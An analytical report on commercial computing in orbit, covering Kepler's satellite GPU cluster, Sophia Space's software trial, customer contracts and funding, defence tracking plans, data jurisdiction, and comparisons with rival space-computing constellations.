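The strongest way Kepler could separate its customers is to give each one its own computer. DCD's *Axiom Space purchases Kepler on orbit compute payloads* reported that Kepler offered this in 2025. But each satellite has four modules, so it could serve at most four customers this way, and a module sits idle whenever its customer has nothing to run.

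Containers let many customers share a module. The kernel restricts each container to its own files and programs and limits its memory and processor time. The containers share that kernel, so a flaw in it can let a program in one container reach the others. Virtual machines add protection by giving each customer a separate kernel, but they use more memory. SpaceOS avoids a full Linux system, which leaves an attacker less code to exploit. Kepler hasn't specified which method it uses.

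Sharing the GPU between customers needs particular care. On an Orin, the GPU and CPU use the same memory. If the system doesn't erase that memory between jobs, the next customer's program might be able to read what remains of the previous customer's images.

An intruder could steal a customer's images or trained model, and might leave no trace. They could also alter results, for example by removing a ship from a list of detections. Overuse is easier to notice, because other jobs on the module run late if one program takes too much memory or makes the module so hot that it slows down. The worst case would be a program reaching the systems that steer the satellite or aim its lasers, because that could affect every customer on the network. Those systems should run on a separate computer that accepts no commands from customers' programs.

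Software like SOOS makes isolation harder because it has to work across satellites. An ordinary image program needs no network access beyond its input and output. SOOS has to contact its copies on other satellites, start jobs there and move data between them, so Kepler must allow it connections that isolation would otherwise block. Those connections should reach only Sophia's own containers. This can be tested by running a program inside the container that tries forbidden actions, such as reading another customer's directory or contacting the flight computer, and checking that each attempt fails and appears in Kepler's log.

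### The November deployment

Sophia Space (2026) announced the "first in-space deployment" of SOOS, across "multiple" Kepler satellites, late on 18 November California time. This was in the fourth quarter, as the companies had planned in April.

EconoTimes reported that the company called the deployment an initial demonstration that would support further validation. The company didn't identify the satellites, publish any measurements, or say whether it had tried the applications mentioned in April, which included AI weather forecasting and tracking objects in space.

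According to EconoTimes, Payload reported that SOOS ran on several processors aboard each of two spacecraft and moved between them over an optical link. It also reported that Sophia had a customer and had extended its contract with Kepler. Sophia's announcement confirmed none of this. The April reports also gave the number of spacecraft as two, which makes that detail more believable, though both accounts could be based on the same plan.

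"Moved between them" could mean that the first satellite sent a copy of the software to the second, which then started it from the beginning. It could also mean that SOOS paused a running job, sent its memory and progress across, and continued it on the other satellite from the same point. Transferring a running job is much harder, and is what a customer would want when a satellite overheats in the middle of a long job.

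The satellites came from Kepler's first tranche, according to ServerNews' *Sophia Space запустила на спутниках Kepler ПО для орбитальных вычислений* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the trade site Datacenter Dynamics. This supports the conclusion that Sophia used existing computers. ServerNews adds that Sophia plans to extend what SOOS can do, try more complex distributed jobs and add TILE hardware as it reaches orbit. It also mentions triple redundancy in the operating system but doesn't explain it. If this means three copies that can vote, it would suit the majority rule described above.

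### What would count as success

Installing the software shows that Sophia could package it, send it to the satellites and load it there. Kepler's customers need to know more than that, and some results could sound better than they are.

| Measure | A convincing result | A weaker result that could pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | The number finished out of all those submitted | A list of successful jobs |
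| Uptime | The share of a fixed period when SOOS could accept work | The satellite stayed switched on |
| Recovery time | The time from a deliberate fault until the job resumes, over many attempts | One restart with help from the ground |
| Correct output | The same inputs give matching answers in orbit and on the ground | The program ended without an error |
| Shared work | Both satellites work on one job while its data crosses the laser link | Each satellite runs a job loaded beforehand |

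The number of jobs matters. If ten jobs run and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300 successes in a row, that upper limit falls to about 1%. Uptime also needs a stated period. An uptime of 99% over 30 days allows 7.2 hours of interruption, which would be harmless for overnight processing but serious for fire alerts.

Recovery time includes more than the restart. Suppose SOOS takes two minutes to decide that a satellite has failed and 30 seconds to start the job elsewhere. If the job saves its progress every ten minutes, it also repeats five minutes of work on average, so the customer loses about seven and a half minutes. Sophia should publish the longest recovery time as well as the average.

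The ground test used to check the output should run the same software on the same model of Orin. Tiny differences between the two outputs can be harmless, since a GPU may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The testers should decide beforehand how much difference they will accept. The ground test of the Φsat-2 program shows that a near-exact match is possible.

Sharing work between satellites over a laser link is the result most specific to this trial. A satellite that processes 100 megabytes per second would need about 17 minutes to process 100 gigabytes of images alone. If it sent half of them to a neighbour that works at the same speed, both should finish in a little over eight minutes, because the link can deliver images faster than the neighbour processes them. A measured time close to 17 minutes would mean that the second satellite had contributed almost nothing.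 The test should also record how much data crossed the link, because two satellites with the images already on board could finish just as quickly without it.

Sophia hadn't released any of these figures by its November announcement. If Payload's report is right, the software has at least been sent over a live link, which most of the other measures don't require.

### The Apex flight and the $300 million plan

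The trial prepares for a satellite with Sophia's own computers. In June 2026 Sophia chose Apex, an American company that builds satellites to standard designs, to supply the bus for a 2027 mission. A bus is the body of a satellite, with its power, steering and radio, to which the customer adds its own equipment. This will be the first flight of TILE, and unnamed customers will run tests on it, according to Via Satellite's *Sophia Space Raises $7M, Selects Apex Space Bus for Orbital Compute Demo* (2026). In February the company had expected the mission in late 2027 or early 2028, and in April it said the second half of 2027.

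SOOS will also have to manage the hardware on that satellite. The Kepler trial is better preparation for scheduling jobs and handling a lost link than for managing hardware. The trial is also very small compared with what Sophia eventually wants. Two Kepler satellites have eight processors in total, while an array of 2,500 tiles with four processors each would have 10,000. Software that copes with eight may still struggle with 10,000, because failures would be routine and tracking every processor would itself take computing time.

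DeMillo calls Sophia's approach "crawl, walk, run". SpaceNews' *Sophia Space claims $10 million in seed round* reports that for the next several years the company will sell tiles to customers who want computing on or beside their own satellites, and that large data centres will come later.

In June, Sophia was finalising a $7 million round to fund this, according to Via Satellite. It was raising the money through SAFEs, agreements in which investors pay now and receive shares when a later round sets the price. In November, ServerNews put the total raised at more than $22 million, which would mean at least $8.5 million since February. It also reported that investor demand had exceeded the planned amount, so the round probably closed above its target.

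A satellite network needs far more money. In September, Sophia Space (2026) announced a $300 million "financing framework" with SLI, an aerospace leasing specialist, for ten planned satellites. *Sophia Space and SLI strike $300M deal to finance data satellites* (Boyle, 2026) describes it as a long-term operating lease. Typically, the financing company buys the equipment and the user pays rent, which is how airlines get many of their aircraft. Sophia wouldn't have to raise the purchase price, but it would owe rent even if its customers didn't buy enough computing to cover it.

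The commitments differ in how firm they are:

| Plan | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| SOOS trial on Kepler's present satellites | An agreement that Sophia has begun to carry out |
| Sophia nodes on future Kepler satellites | The companies agreed only to explore it |
| Apex bus for the 2027 flight | Sophia has chosen the supplier, and probably has a contract |
| $300 million for ten satellites | A framework, so SLI may not yet have to pay anything |

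APSCC's *Sophia Space Selects Apex to Power Real Time Computing in Orbit* (2026) calls the Apex arrangement a "deal" but gives no price or cancellation terms. The flight is due the following year, so Sophia would need a firm order soon if it didn't already have one.

The SLI figure is easier to misread, because headlines about a "$300M deal" make it sound as if the money is already committed. A framework sets out how the parties intend to do business, and they usually sign binding contracts later, once the borrower has met certain conditions. ServerNews also gives the sum as "up to" $300 million, which suggests that it is a maximum. Sophia and SLI may have made some terms binding already, such as a period in which Sophia can't negotiate with other lenders, but that wouldn't oblige SLI to buy ten satellites.

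## Judging demand: customers, contracts and funding

Sophia Space runs software on Kepler's processors, but many of the 18 customers that the press reported in April 2026 may never run anything there. Kepler hasn't published the list, so the best way to check is to see who has announced a deal and what each bought.

### How many of the 18 have names

By 13 April, when Sophia signed, five organisations had deals that Kepler could fairly count as sales: Axiom Space, the German wildfire-detection company OroraTech, the satellite maker NanoAvionics, the European Space Agency, and Defence Research and Development Canada, the defence department's research agency. Counting Sophia, NASA, General Atomics and the Canadian Space Agency would bring the total to nine. Between 9 and 13 of the 18 are therefore unidentified.

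On 1 April, the Government of Canada (2026) listed "customer connectivity trials" among the activities still to come on the ten satellites, so few of the 18 can have been using the new network regularly. The count may also include users of Kepler's older radio satellites.

The table adds two companies, NorthStar and Vyoma, whose hosting contracts came after April.

| Organisation | What it agreed to | Which satellites | Does it use Kepler's GPUs? |
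|---|---|---|---|
| Axiom Space | Bought two computers, with options on more | Probably the first tranche | It bought computing, perhaps on separate hardware |
| Sophia Space | Software trial | First tranche | Yes |
| NanoAvionics | Committed to capacity that it can resell | The Kepler network | Only if its customers do |
| Defence Research and Development Canada | Research and demonstrations | First tranche | Probably, for one part |
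| OroraTech | Hosted heat sensors | First and second tranches | Possibly |
| NorthStar | Hosted sensors that track objects in orbit | Future satellites | Unknown |
| Vyoma | Hosted sensors that track objects in orbit | ESA demonstration satellite and ten satellites due in 2028 | Unknown |
| ESA | A satellite to test laser links | One new satellite | No sign of it |
| Canadian Space Agency | A concept study | None | No |
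| NASA | Unpaid exchange of information | None yet | No |
| General Atomics | Joint laser test | A test satellite | No |

#### Buyers of computing

Axiom is the clearest case of demand because it paid for computers and has options to buy more, but those computers may not be among the 40 Nvidia modules. Kepler Communications called them "computing payloads", while DCD described nodes that Axiom was developing itself. Axiom told DCD that it expected early customers to include national security bodies and Earth observation companies, which would keep backups of their most sensitive data in orbit. Backups need storage and a secure link but hardly any GPU time.

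Axiom plans to sell its capacity to others. Its executive chairman, Kam Ghaffarian, said in Axiom Space's announcement that it had "agreements in place with users around the world", but he didn't name any. NanoAvionics also committed to buying capacity so that it could offer relay and computing to its own customers (NanoAvionics, 2026). Kepler chose NanoAvionics as its preferred European supplier of satellite bodies for hosted missions, which gives NanoAvionics a second reason to work with Kepler. Sophia is developing a computing service too.

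These three companies are therefore all potential sellers of orbital computing. Their contracts show that other firms expect a market, but most of the end users are still unknown. If Axiom and NanoAvionics can't find customers, they have little reason to order more from Kepler.

The Canadian defence contract is better evidence of a use for computing in orbit. Kepler Communications says in *Kepler Awarded Contract to Support Canadian Arctic Defence* (2025) that it will compress satellite images and process data in orbit as part of demonstrations with a ground terminal in northern Canada. The contract runs for several years, but it is for research and does not commit the military to any regular service.

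#### Buyers of space for instruments

OroraTech has gone furthest of the hosted customers. It launched four heat sensors on Kepler's satellites in January 2026, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *OroraTech and Kepler to Launch World's First Thermal Livestream of Earth* (2026). In May, OroraTech (2026) announced the first images from the sensors and said the sensors had found a fire that no other satellite in low orbit had detected. This shows that the sensors work and that their data reaches the ground, though one fire isn't enough to establish an accuracy rate.

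OroraTech computes its results in orbit, but the announcements don't make clear whether it uses Kepler's GPUs or a processor inside its own instrument. Its FOREST-2 satellite already detects fires on board, so it could have built the same ability into the hosted sensors. Which processor it uses is the most useful detail OroraTech could publish for judging demand for Kepler's computers.

The company has since booked ten more sensors on the second tranche, for a total of 15, according to the title of an announcement linked in Reevely (2026), *Kepler raises US$430M to launch hundreds more satellites and hire 1,000 people*. That total implies five earlier sensors, one more than the four in the January report. A repeat order more than twice the size of the first is among the best signs of demand for any Kepler service, though the service is hosting.

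NorthStar, a Montreal company, signed its hosting agreement on 27 August, according to *NorthStar and Kepler to expand network, SDA services* in Intelligence Community News (SDA is space domain awareness, the tracking of objects in orbit). Its sensors must be for future satellites, since the present ones were already in space. SpaceQ writes that NorthStar's effort to build its own constellation has "effectively restarted at zero". That gives the company a strong reason to rent space on someone else's satellites. NorthStar was also planning to join the New York Stock Exchange by merging with a listed shell company, at a valuation of $300 million, and its ability to pay for many sensors may depend on that merger.

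Vyoma, a Munich company in the same business, belongs to the group that Kepler leads for ESA's HydRON project, and ESA (2026) lists a camera for watching objects in orbit among the equipment on the demonstration satellite. Deutscher reports that in November Vyoma also signed up to put sensors on ten of the satellites due in 2028. Vyoma says its observations from the ESA mission will be "downloaded and processed" with almost no delay. That order suggests processing on the ground, which would make Vyoma more a relay customer than a computing one.

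#### Agencies and test partners

Kepler's contracts with space agencies are weaker evidence of demand for computing than they appear. ESA is paying Kepler to build a satellite that tests laser links. The Canadian Space Agency has contracted Kepler for a study, announced in Kepler Communications' *Kepler Selected by Canadian Space Agency to Develop Next-Generation Earth Observation Concept*.

NASA and Kepler don't charge each other under their agreement, which SatNews' *Kepler enters Space Act Agreement with NASA's Communications Services Project* (2024) describes as "non-reimbursable". The Communications Services Project has separate, funded agreements with other relay companies. NASA wants commercial relay services ready for its missions by 2030, and according to the agreement, learning about Kepler's network will help it prepare to buy them. NASA could become a large relay customer, but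 it isn't one yet. General Atomics supplied the aircraft terminal for a joint test, which doesn't make it a customer either.

### How Kepler sells the service

Kepler Communications lists four products:

- Kepler Connect relays data from a customer's satellite.
- Kepler Compute provides processing in orbit.
- Kepler Hosted carries a customer's instrument on a Kepler satellite, with power, data relay and access to the computers.
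- Kepler ISR sells information from sensors in orbit. The letters stand for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, the military term for watching and gathering information.

Computing customers can buy or lease a computer, or use the shared platform that Kepler announced in March. Buying suits a company like Axiom, which wants to control the machine and resell its capacity, but the buyer bears the loss if the satellite fails early. Kepler's 2025 announcement doesn't make clear whether the purchase or lease price covers data sent through the relay.

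Kepler publishes a price only for data relay, at $1.50 to $10 per gigabyte for customers who commit before the end of 2026, and not for computing or hosting. A customer comparing quotes for those services would need to know whether each price covers a whole module or the time a job runs, and who pays when radiation interrupts the job.

The relay prices give a rough idea of what computing in orbit might be worth. Suppose an instrument on a Kepler satellite collects a terabyte of data and its owner needs only the detections. If hosted customers pay the listed prices, sending everything would cost $1,500 at the slowest rate or $10,000 streamed live. The satellite's computers would take 2 hours 47 minutes to process the data at 100 megabytes per second. Computing would then save money if it cost less than about $540 an hour for data that can wait, or $3,600 an hour for live data.

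### The $430 million round

On 30 November 2026, Kepler announced it had raised $430 million (C$615 million) from investors led by Georgian, a Canadian firm that buys stakes in growing companies. The round is more than four times the size of the previous one, in 2023, and brings the total raised to over $650 million, Boucher reports. Kepler put its value above $1 billion but gave no exact figure.

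Three of the investors are Crown corporations, which the Canadian state owns: the Business Development Bank of Canada, Export Development Canada and the Canada Infrastructure Bank. All three make loans, but here they bought shares, because the round contained no debt. Kepler does not have to repay this money, and the Canadian public shares in the loss if the business fails. Reevely reports that the infrastructure bank had never bought shares in a company before. All the investors in the round bought only newly issued shares, according to *Kepler's $430-million USD Series D launches Canadian space tech* (2026), so the money went to the company and not to earlier shareholders.

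The state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada first invested in Kepler in 2016. In April 2026, a federal development agency added C$7 million to help the company bring its first tranche of satellites into service. The Canadian state therefore part-owns Kepler, subsidises its development and buys from it through its defence and space agencies. This money is good evidence that Canada wants such a company to exist, but weaker evidence that customers would pay the full cost of the service.

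Kepler plans to spend the money on more satellites, bigger computers, sensors, sales staff and a factory ten times the size of its present one. Chief executive Mina Mitry told Ladurantaye that the company would hire about 1,000 people over roughly three years. If each cost C$150,000 a year, the new staff would eventually cost C$150 million a year, a quarter of the round. Mitry expects to seek more money within six to twelve months, after announcing several large contracts. Investors in this round were therefore betting partly on contracts that Kepler had yet to announce.

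Reports of Kepler's long-term plan differ widely. Reevely writes of hundreds more satellites, while Deutscher gives a long-term rate of ten every two years. At that rate, two hundred would take 40 years. Mitry's plan falls between the two, with about 30 satellites in 2028 and further launches in 2029 and 2030.

#### Tenfold growth from an unknown start

Mitry said the business had grown tenfold "by every measure", including revenue, bookings and customers. In its announcement, the company claims this growth only for customers and doesn't disclose revenue.

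The claim of tenfold customer growth can be roughly tested. Axiom, OroraTech, ESA and the Canadian defence agency all had agreements with Kepler by the end of November 2025. If Kepler counted those four as customers, tenfold growth would mean at least 40 a year later. If it counted only customers receiving a service, it could have started with one or two and would now have ten or twenty. Both readings fit the reported 18 in April, but they imply businesses of very different sizes.

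Revenue growth is also weak evidence of demand, because a company that had not yet launched its main network could multiply a small income by ten with a few advance payments. Kepler says some of the new money will support it as it works through its contracted backlog, the orders that customers have signed but Kepler has yet to fulfil. An outsider could learn more from the size of that backlog, and how much of it is for computing, than from the growth rate.

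### Missile tracking with computers beside the sensors

Mitry told Ladurantaye that a large share of the money would go to defence, to turn the relay network into a platform for detecting and tracking airborne threats with sensors that Kepler will own or operate. He said Kepler had been selling its ISR product to national defence agencies for some time, but didn't name them.

He described targets including hypersonic weapons and fast jets, travelling at Mach 15 or above. No jet comes near that speed, so the figure must refer to missiles. At a height of 30 kilometres, Mach 15 is about 4.5 kilometres per second. Such a missile would travel 8,100 kilometres in the 30 minutes that Mitry gives as a typical wait for satellite data, and 3.4 kilometres in the 750 milliseconds that Kepler allows for its relay.

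A fast relay solves only part of the problem, because the sensor has to watch all the time. A missile shows up in infrared as a small hot point moving against clouds and ground. To find it, a program compares each picture with earlier ones, removes the background and joins the moving points into a track. Kepler hasn't published details of its sensors, but one with 16 million pixels, taking ten pictures a second at 14 bits per pixel, would produce 2.24 gigabits per second. That would fill a laser link continuously, leaving no room on it for a second sensor on the same satellite.

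A customer with an open relay can often do just as well by sending raw wildfire or ship images to the ground. Here, though, the computer has to be next to the sensor, because sending down the raw data would quickly fill the network. The computer would need to process about 280 megabytes per second, or 70 for each of a satellite's four modules, and would send down only a short message for each track.

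Missile tracking also suits a cluster. One camera can measure the direction of a missile but not its distance, so two satellites must observe it at the same moment and combine their measurements. They exchange only a few numbers, which the laser links can easily carry, but their clocks have to agree closely. For a missile moving at 4.5 kilometres per second, an error of ten milliseconds would shift the estimated position by 45 metres.

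False alarms are more dangerous in missile warning than in most image processing. In September 1983, Soviet warning satellites falsely reported American missile launches because their system registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Low sunlight often hits cloud tops beneath Kepler's dawn-dusk orbit, so missile-warning software on its satellites would need thorough testing on such scenes.

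#### How much ten satellites could watch

Mitry gave the example of a missile flying from Russia to Canada. Ten satellites couldn't watch that whole route. Even if the present ten were evenly spaced and each carried a sensor that could see to the horizon in every direction, they could continuously watch an object 30 kilometres up only north of about 74 degrees latitude, which is north of the whole Canadian mainland. Further south, coverage would be intermittent as the Earth turned under the ring of satellites. Following a missile with two satellites at once would shrink the area of continuous coverage further.

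Kepler therefore needs many more satellites for this service, which helps explain the size of the round. It also hasn't yet won the main Canadian contract. The Government of Canada said in April that its C$7 million would "position" Kepler to take part in a military project called Defence Enhanced Surveillance from Space. Mitry also cited space defence budgets of $26 billion in Canada, €35 billion in Germany and $10 billion in Britain. Those sums cover everything from launches to communications, and he didn't say how much Kepler might get.

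### General computing or a surveillance service

In missile tracking, the computers are a component of Kepler's own product, whereas customers for general computing pay for processor time to run their own programs. A defence ministry buying missile tracking pays for warnings, and may not care how many GPUs Kepler uses or whether the processing takes place in orbit, as long as the warnings are accurate and arrive in time.

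Most of the evidence from November points to the second kind of business. Mitry compared Kepler to Amazon Web Services, which rents computers to anyone, but the main use he described was Kepler's own detection and tracking. Reevely also writes that the satellites' computing capacity is for the company's own programs. Mitry said the customers who care most about getting data within milliseconds work in disaster response and space defence. These users are important, but there aren't many of them.

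Military orders may well pay for powerful satellites, with Kepler renting out the spare capacity. That would make orbital computing cheaper for other customers. But a sensor that watches continuously leaves its computer little spare time, and a government is likely to want priority in a crisis. A commercial customer should ask whether Kepler can stop the customer's jobs for military work, and how much notice it would give.

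The $430 million therefore shows strong demand for surveillance from orbit, at least among investors and the Canadian state, but it is weak evidence that many companies want to rent a GPU in space. Kepler could provide better evidence by publishing how many processor-hours outside customers paid for.

### Whose law covers the data

Mitry told Ladurantaye that he chose a Canadian lead investor because Kepler offers a "sovereign, neutral alternative" for Canada, the United States and the rest of the world. The Business Development Bank of Canada says that SpaceX has a comparable laser network but concentrates on the American market, and that some governments don't want to depend on one supplier or one country.

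Data in orbit is still subject to national law. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it in space. For a Toronto operator like Kepler, that would normally be Canada, and Canadian courts can give orders to a Canadian company wherever its satellites are registered. The Canadian government also licenses Earth-observation satellites and can restrict their operation for national security reasons. A foreign customer of Kepler would therefore replace dependence on the US government with some dependence on the Canadian government.

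American law can still apply to some of the data. Kepler has a subsidiary in Sterling, Virginia, and in October it appointed a president to expand its sales to the American government and companies. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can require communications and computing companies within their jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. Whether an order to the subsidiary would cover the parent's data depends on what the subsidiary can access, and perhaps on how much business the parent does in the United States. Kepler could reduce the risk by giving the American staff no access to other customers' files, but it doesn't say on its product pages whether it does this.

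Axiom's two computers are a simpler case because Axiom is an American company. American authorities can order it to hand over data it controls on them, even though the satellites carrying them are Canadian. Yet Axiom suggested to DCD that banks and hospitals might use orbital computers for "digitally sovereign" data. A German bank that wanted this would have to check who runs the computer as well as who owns the satellite.

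SpaceX launched Kepler's current satellites, and both rockets Kepler has chosen for 2028 are also American. American regulators review the cargo of commercial launches and can reject it on security grounds, so they could delay or block Kepler's expansion, but a launch gives them no access to data on a satellite afterwards. SpaceX is also the only rival in real-time data that Mitry named, so Kepler depends on its main competitor to reach orbit. Canada is putting C$200 million into a spaceport, which could eventually give Kepler another choice.

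"Neutral" also has a narrow meaning here. Kepler works for the Canadian military, seeks American government business and describes Russia as a threat to monitor with its sensors. It can give allied countries a non-American supplier, but a country outside those alliances is unlikely to see it as neutral.

The data's route also matters, because a file that comes down at a ground station in another country passes through equipment under that country's law. Encryption protects a file in transit as long as no one but the customer holds the key. It gives less protection when the customer uses Kepler's GPUs, because a computer normally has to decrypt images before it can process them. For a customer with strict data rules, the relay is therefore less risky than the computers. Such a customer should have the contract name the ground stations Kepler may use and the staff who can access the machines.

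## Judging scale: how the cluster compares with other computing in orbit

When Sophia Space signed in April 2026, The American Bazaar described Kepler's satellites as "the largest compute cluster currently in orbit". Kepler was more cautious in its own March announcement, claiming only to be the first to combine computing across a constellation with a commercial laser relay.

"Largest" could refer to the number of GPUs, their combined peak speed, the number of satellites linked by laser, or the number of outside users. Kepler doesn't come first on every measure.

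### What else is in orbit

The table covers groups of satellites whose main purpose is computing, and a few single machines. It leaves out imaging satellites such as Planet's Pelicans, which use their processors for their own pictures. Speeds are each system's combined peak, in TOPS.

| System | Launch | Processors | Peak speed | Links between satellites | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiansuan, a Beijing university's constellation | From 2021 | Unknown, on 16 satellites | Unknown | Unknown | Regular experimental service, over 100 users |
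| Three-Body | 14 May 2025 | Unknown, on 12 satellites | 5,000 | Laser, up to 100 gigabits per second; six satellites linked by February 2026 | Had deployed 20 AI models by July 2026 |
| Starcloud's first satellite | November 2025 | One Nvidia H100 | Nearly 4,000 | None, as it flew alone | Test satellite; has trained a model |
| Kepler | 11 January 2026 | 40 Jetson Orin modules on ten satellites | 1,360–11,000 | Laser, about 2.2 gigabits per second; all ten linked | On sale |
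| Axiom's two nodes | 11 January 2026 | Possibly some of Kepler's 40 | Unknown | Kepler's lasers | In orbit |
| Xingshu Tiansuan's first group | July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | First of a planned 1,000 satellites |
| Three Chinese test satellites | 24 July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Technology tests |
| ADA Space's new group | 14 October 2026 | Unknown, on eight satellites | Unknown | Laser, speed unknown | Technology tests |

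Three-Body is the closest rival. Zhejiang Lab, a research institute in Hangzhou, leads the project with the Chinese company ADA Space, according to OODA Loop's *China launches first of 2,800 satellites for AI space computing constellation*. ADA Space also counts Three-Body's 12 satellites as the first group of its own "Star Compute" programme, so adding the two programmes together counts those satellites twice.

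Five of the eight systems are Chinese, and three of those reached orbit after April. Reuters' *Shanghai Xingshu launches first constellation of its space-based computing project* (2026) describes a company's plan for an open platform in three phases, and The News International's *China launches first of 1,000 space-computing satellites* (2026) gives its intended size. The company calls its project the Tiansuan Constellation, as does the Beijing university, so the two may be connected. Hu and Song (2026) reported in *China Launches Three Test Satellites for Space-Based AI Computing* that the three test satellites went up six days after that announcement.

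#### Axiom's nodes and Kepler's 40 modules

It is still unclear whether Axiom Space's two computers are among the 40 modules. Kepler Communications sold them as its own payloads, so if each is one satellite's complete computer, Axiom owns eight of the 40 modules. But Axiom's product page *Orbital Data Centers* refers to "Axiom Space compute hardware", which could mean separate machines. Until one of the companies clarifies this, it is safer not to add Axiom's nodes to Kepler's total.

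The same page lists the nodes' laser links at 2.5 gigabytes per second, eight times the real speed. Axiom Space's original announcement (2025) correctly gave the figure in gigabits.

Axiom's next node should be easier to count because it will be on the International Space Station. Axiom Space (2025) plans to install it in 2027 with more than a petabyte of storage, over 125 times the 8 terabytes that Kepler offers a hosted customer.

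### Where the "largest" claim holds

Kepler's 40 GPUs were the highest published count in orbit in April and still are. The Chinese operators may have more, but they advertise computing speed and the number of satellites, not GPU counts.

Whether Kepler's cluster has a higher peak speed than Three-Body depends on which Orin model Kepler flies. Its 40 modules would each need more than 125 TOPS to beat Three-Body's total of 5,000, and four of the seven Orin models are rated above that. Nvidia's ratings, however, are doubled by assuming the chips can skip zeros in their calculations. If Three-Body's figure isn't doubled in the same way, the Orin ratings must be halved for comparison, and only the fastest model would put Kepler ahead, with 5,500 TOPS.

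Xataka On's *China Takes Another Step Toward Conquering the Tech and Space Sectors* reports up to 744 TOPS per Three-Body satellite. Twelve satellites at that rating would provide 8,928 TOPS, more than the constellation's reported total, so some must carry smaller computers. The 744 figure is exactly three times the rating of Nvidia's AGX Orin Industrial. That may be a coincidence, but if the Chinese satellites use the same family of modules, the two ratings rest on the same assumptions and Kepler's lead is more likely.

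*Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026), which the Hangzhou government's website carried in July, makes the competing claim that Three-Body is the world's largest space-computing constellation by capacity in orbit. Kepler could disprove this by naming the GPU module it uses.

For a job that has to stay on one satellite, Starcloud's satellite, with its single H100, is clearly better than a Kepler satellite. Starcloud also used that chip for what *Starcloud raises $250M to build AI data centers in orbit* (Deutscher, 2026) calls the first AI training run in orbit.

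The claim was sound in April if scale is measured by the number of linked satellites. Kepler had connected all ten of its satellites, while *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026) reports links among six of Three-Body's 12. The Chinese team may have linked the rest since then, which would put it ahead. Three-Body's lasers also have much higher rated speeds.

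Kepler's position has weakened most on outside users. Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) reports that more than 100 users have accessed Tiansuan, compared with a reported 18 customers for Kepler in April. The university also says Tiansuan has supported tests by more than 60 institutions since it began. Tiansuan's users may be researchers who pay little or nothing, so Kepler could still have the largest *commercial* cluster. But it can no longer claim to be the only network of this size that outsiders can use.

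Size also doesn't show how much work a system does. Zhejiang Lab has published more results from jobs run on Three-Body than Kepler has from its cluster. In November 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model on Three-Body surveyed 189 square kilometres of north-west China and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow. Another model classified gamma-ray bursts, which are brief flashes from distant explosions, with a reported accuracy of 99%. Zhejiang Lab didn't report the survey's accuracy or the number of bursts.

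### One satellite with 72 large GPUs

All of these systems are far smaller than the next generation. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia and SpaceX announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 conventional processors. It will fly on SpaceX's planned Starmind satellites and possibly on other spacecraft, according to *The heart of Starmind* (Wall, 2026). *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it will launch in 2027 on SpaceX's Starship rocket.

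A single Starmind satellite with the 3.6 exaflops (3.6 million TOPS) that NVIDIA advertises would have 330 to 2,600 times the peak speed of Kepler's whole cluster.

Nvidia rates Rubin using 4-bit numbers and Orin using 8-bit ones, which roughly doubles Rubin's advantage. But Nvidia doubles Orin's rating by counting the speedup from skipping zeros, so the two differences should roughly cancel out.

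The engineering differs even more than the speed:

- **Power.** Less than a square metre of solar cells can supply four of the fastest Orins. At the output per square metre in Sophia's patent application, a 120-kilowatt rack would need about 390 square metres.
- **Heat.** Kyber Galaxy needs pumped liquid and unfolding radiators, which a few hundred watts of Orin modules can do without.
- **Weight.** Nvidia is aiming for a third of the mass of the ground version. Such racks weigh around one and a half tonnes, so the computer alone could weigh 500 kilograms, more than a complete Kepler satellite.
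- **Communication.** The 72 GPUs exchange data through a circuit board inside one enclosure and can work on one large model together. Kepler's modules are on satellites thousands of kilometres apart.
- **Failure.** A leak in the cooling loop could stop all 72 GPUs at once. Kepler loses four modules if a satellite fails.

In August, NVIDIA (2026) listed power, heat, bandwidth and reliability among the ways orbit differs from a data centre on the ground. Nvidia explains that its partners have to provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. The 2027 launch therefore depends on their hardware and on a rocket that SpaceX is still developing.

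Radiation could also reduce the useful speed. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that an earlier Nvidia space module with two chips might run them in lockstep, so that both do the same calculation and a circuit compares the answers. This catches many silent errors but halves the computing capacity. Nvidia hasn't said that Kyber Galaxy will work this way.

### The other large projects

Starcloud plans to launch its second satellite in 2027 and later to mass-produce a third design that uses 200 kilowatts. Its long-term goal is 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts, or about 227 kilowatts each. Deutscher also describes a fourth design with 2.5 square miles of solar panels, which would supply about 2 gigawatts at the panel output given in Sophia's patent application. In August Starcloud raised $250 million, which is enough to build factories and book launches but far less than the full fleet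 would cost.

Google instead wants many satellites to fly so close together that they can work almost like one machine. Its design has 81 satellites in a formation with a radius of about one kilometre, connected by laser links of up to 10 terabits per second, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). In November 2025 Google said it would launch two test satellites with Planet by early 2027.

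The short distances make those speeds possible. The light reaching a telescope falls with the square of the distance, and the achievable data rate falls with it. Neighbours in Kepler's ring are 4,320 kilometres apart. At 200 metres, the same telescope would catch hundreds of millions of times as much light, enough for many separate signals in different colours. The light's travel time would also fall from 14 milliseconds to less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

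Close formations have their own problems. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* examines a grid of 89 by 90 satellites, each linked to its four neighbours, with each edge of the grid linked to the opposite edge. At a spacing of 200 metres, the grid would be about 18 kilometres across. A link from edge to edge would be nearly 90 times as long as the others, so the received light would be about 8,000 times weaker. Engineers could shorten these links by interleaving the rows, but then other satellites might block the light.

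A cube of 20 satellites on each side would need at most 30 steps to pass a message between any two, compared with 89 for the flat grid. But satellites in a cube can shade one another from the Sun. In either arrangement, a satellite that loses control or collides with debris endangers its close neighbours.

Blue Origin's plans are less specific. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, predicted in October 2025 that companies would build gigawatt data centres in space within 10 to 20 years. The American Bazaar reports that experts don't expect the large data centres SpaceX and Blue Origin have in mind until the 2030s. A Starmind launch in 2027 would be consistent with this, since the first satellite would carry only one rack.

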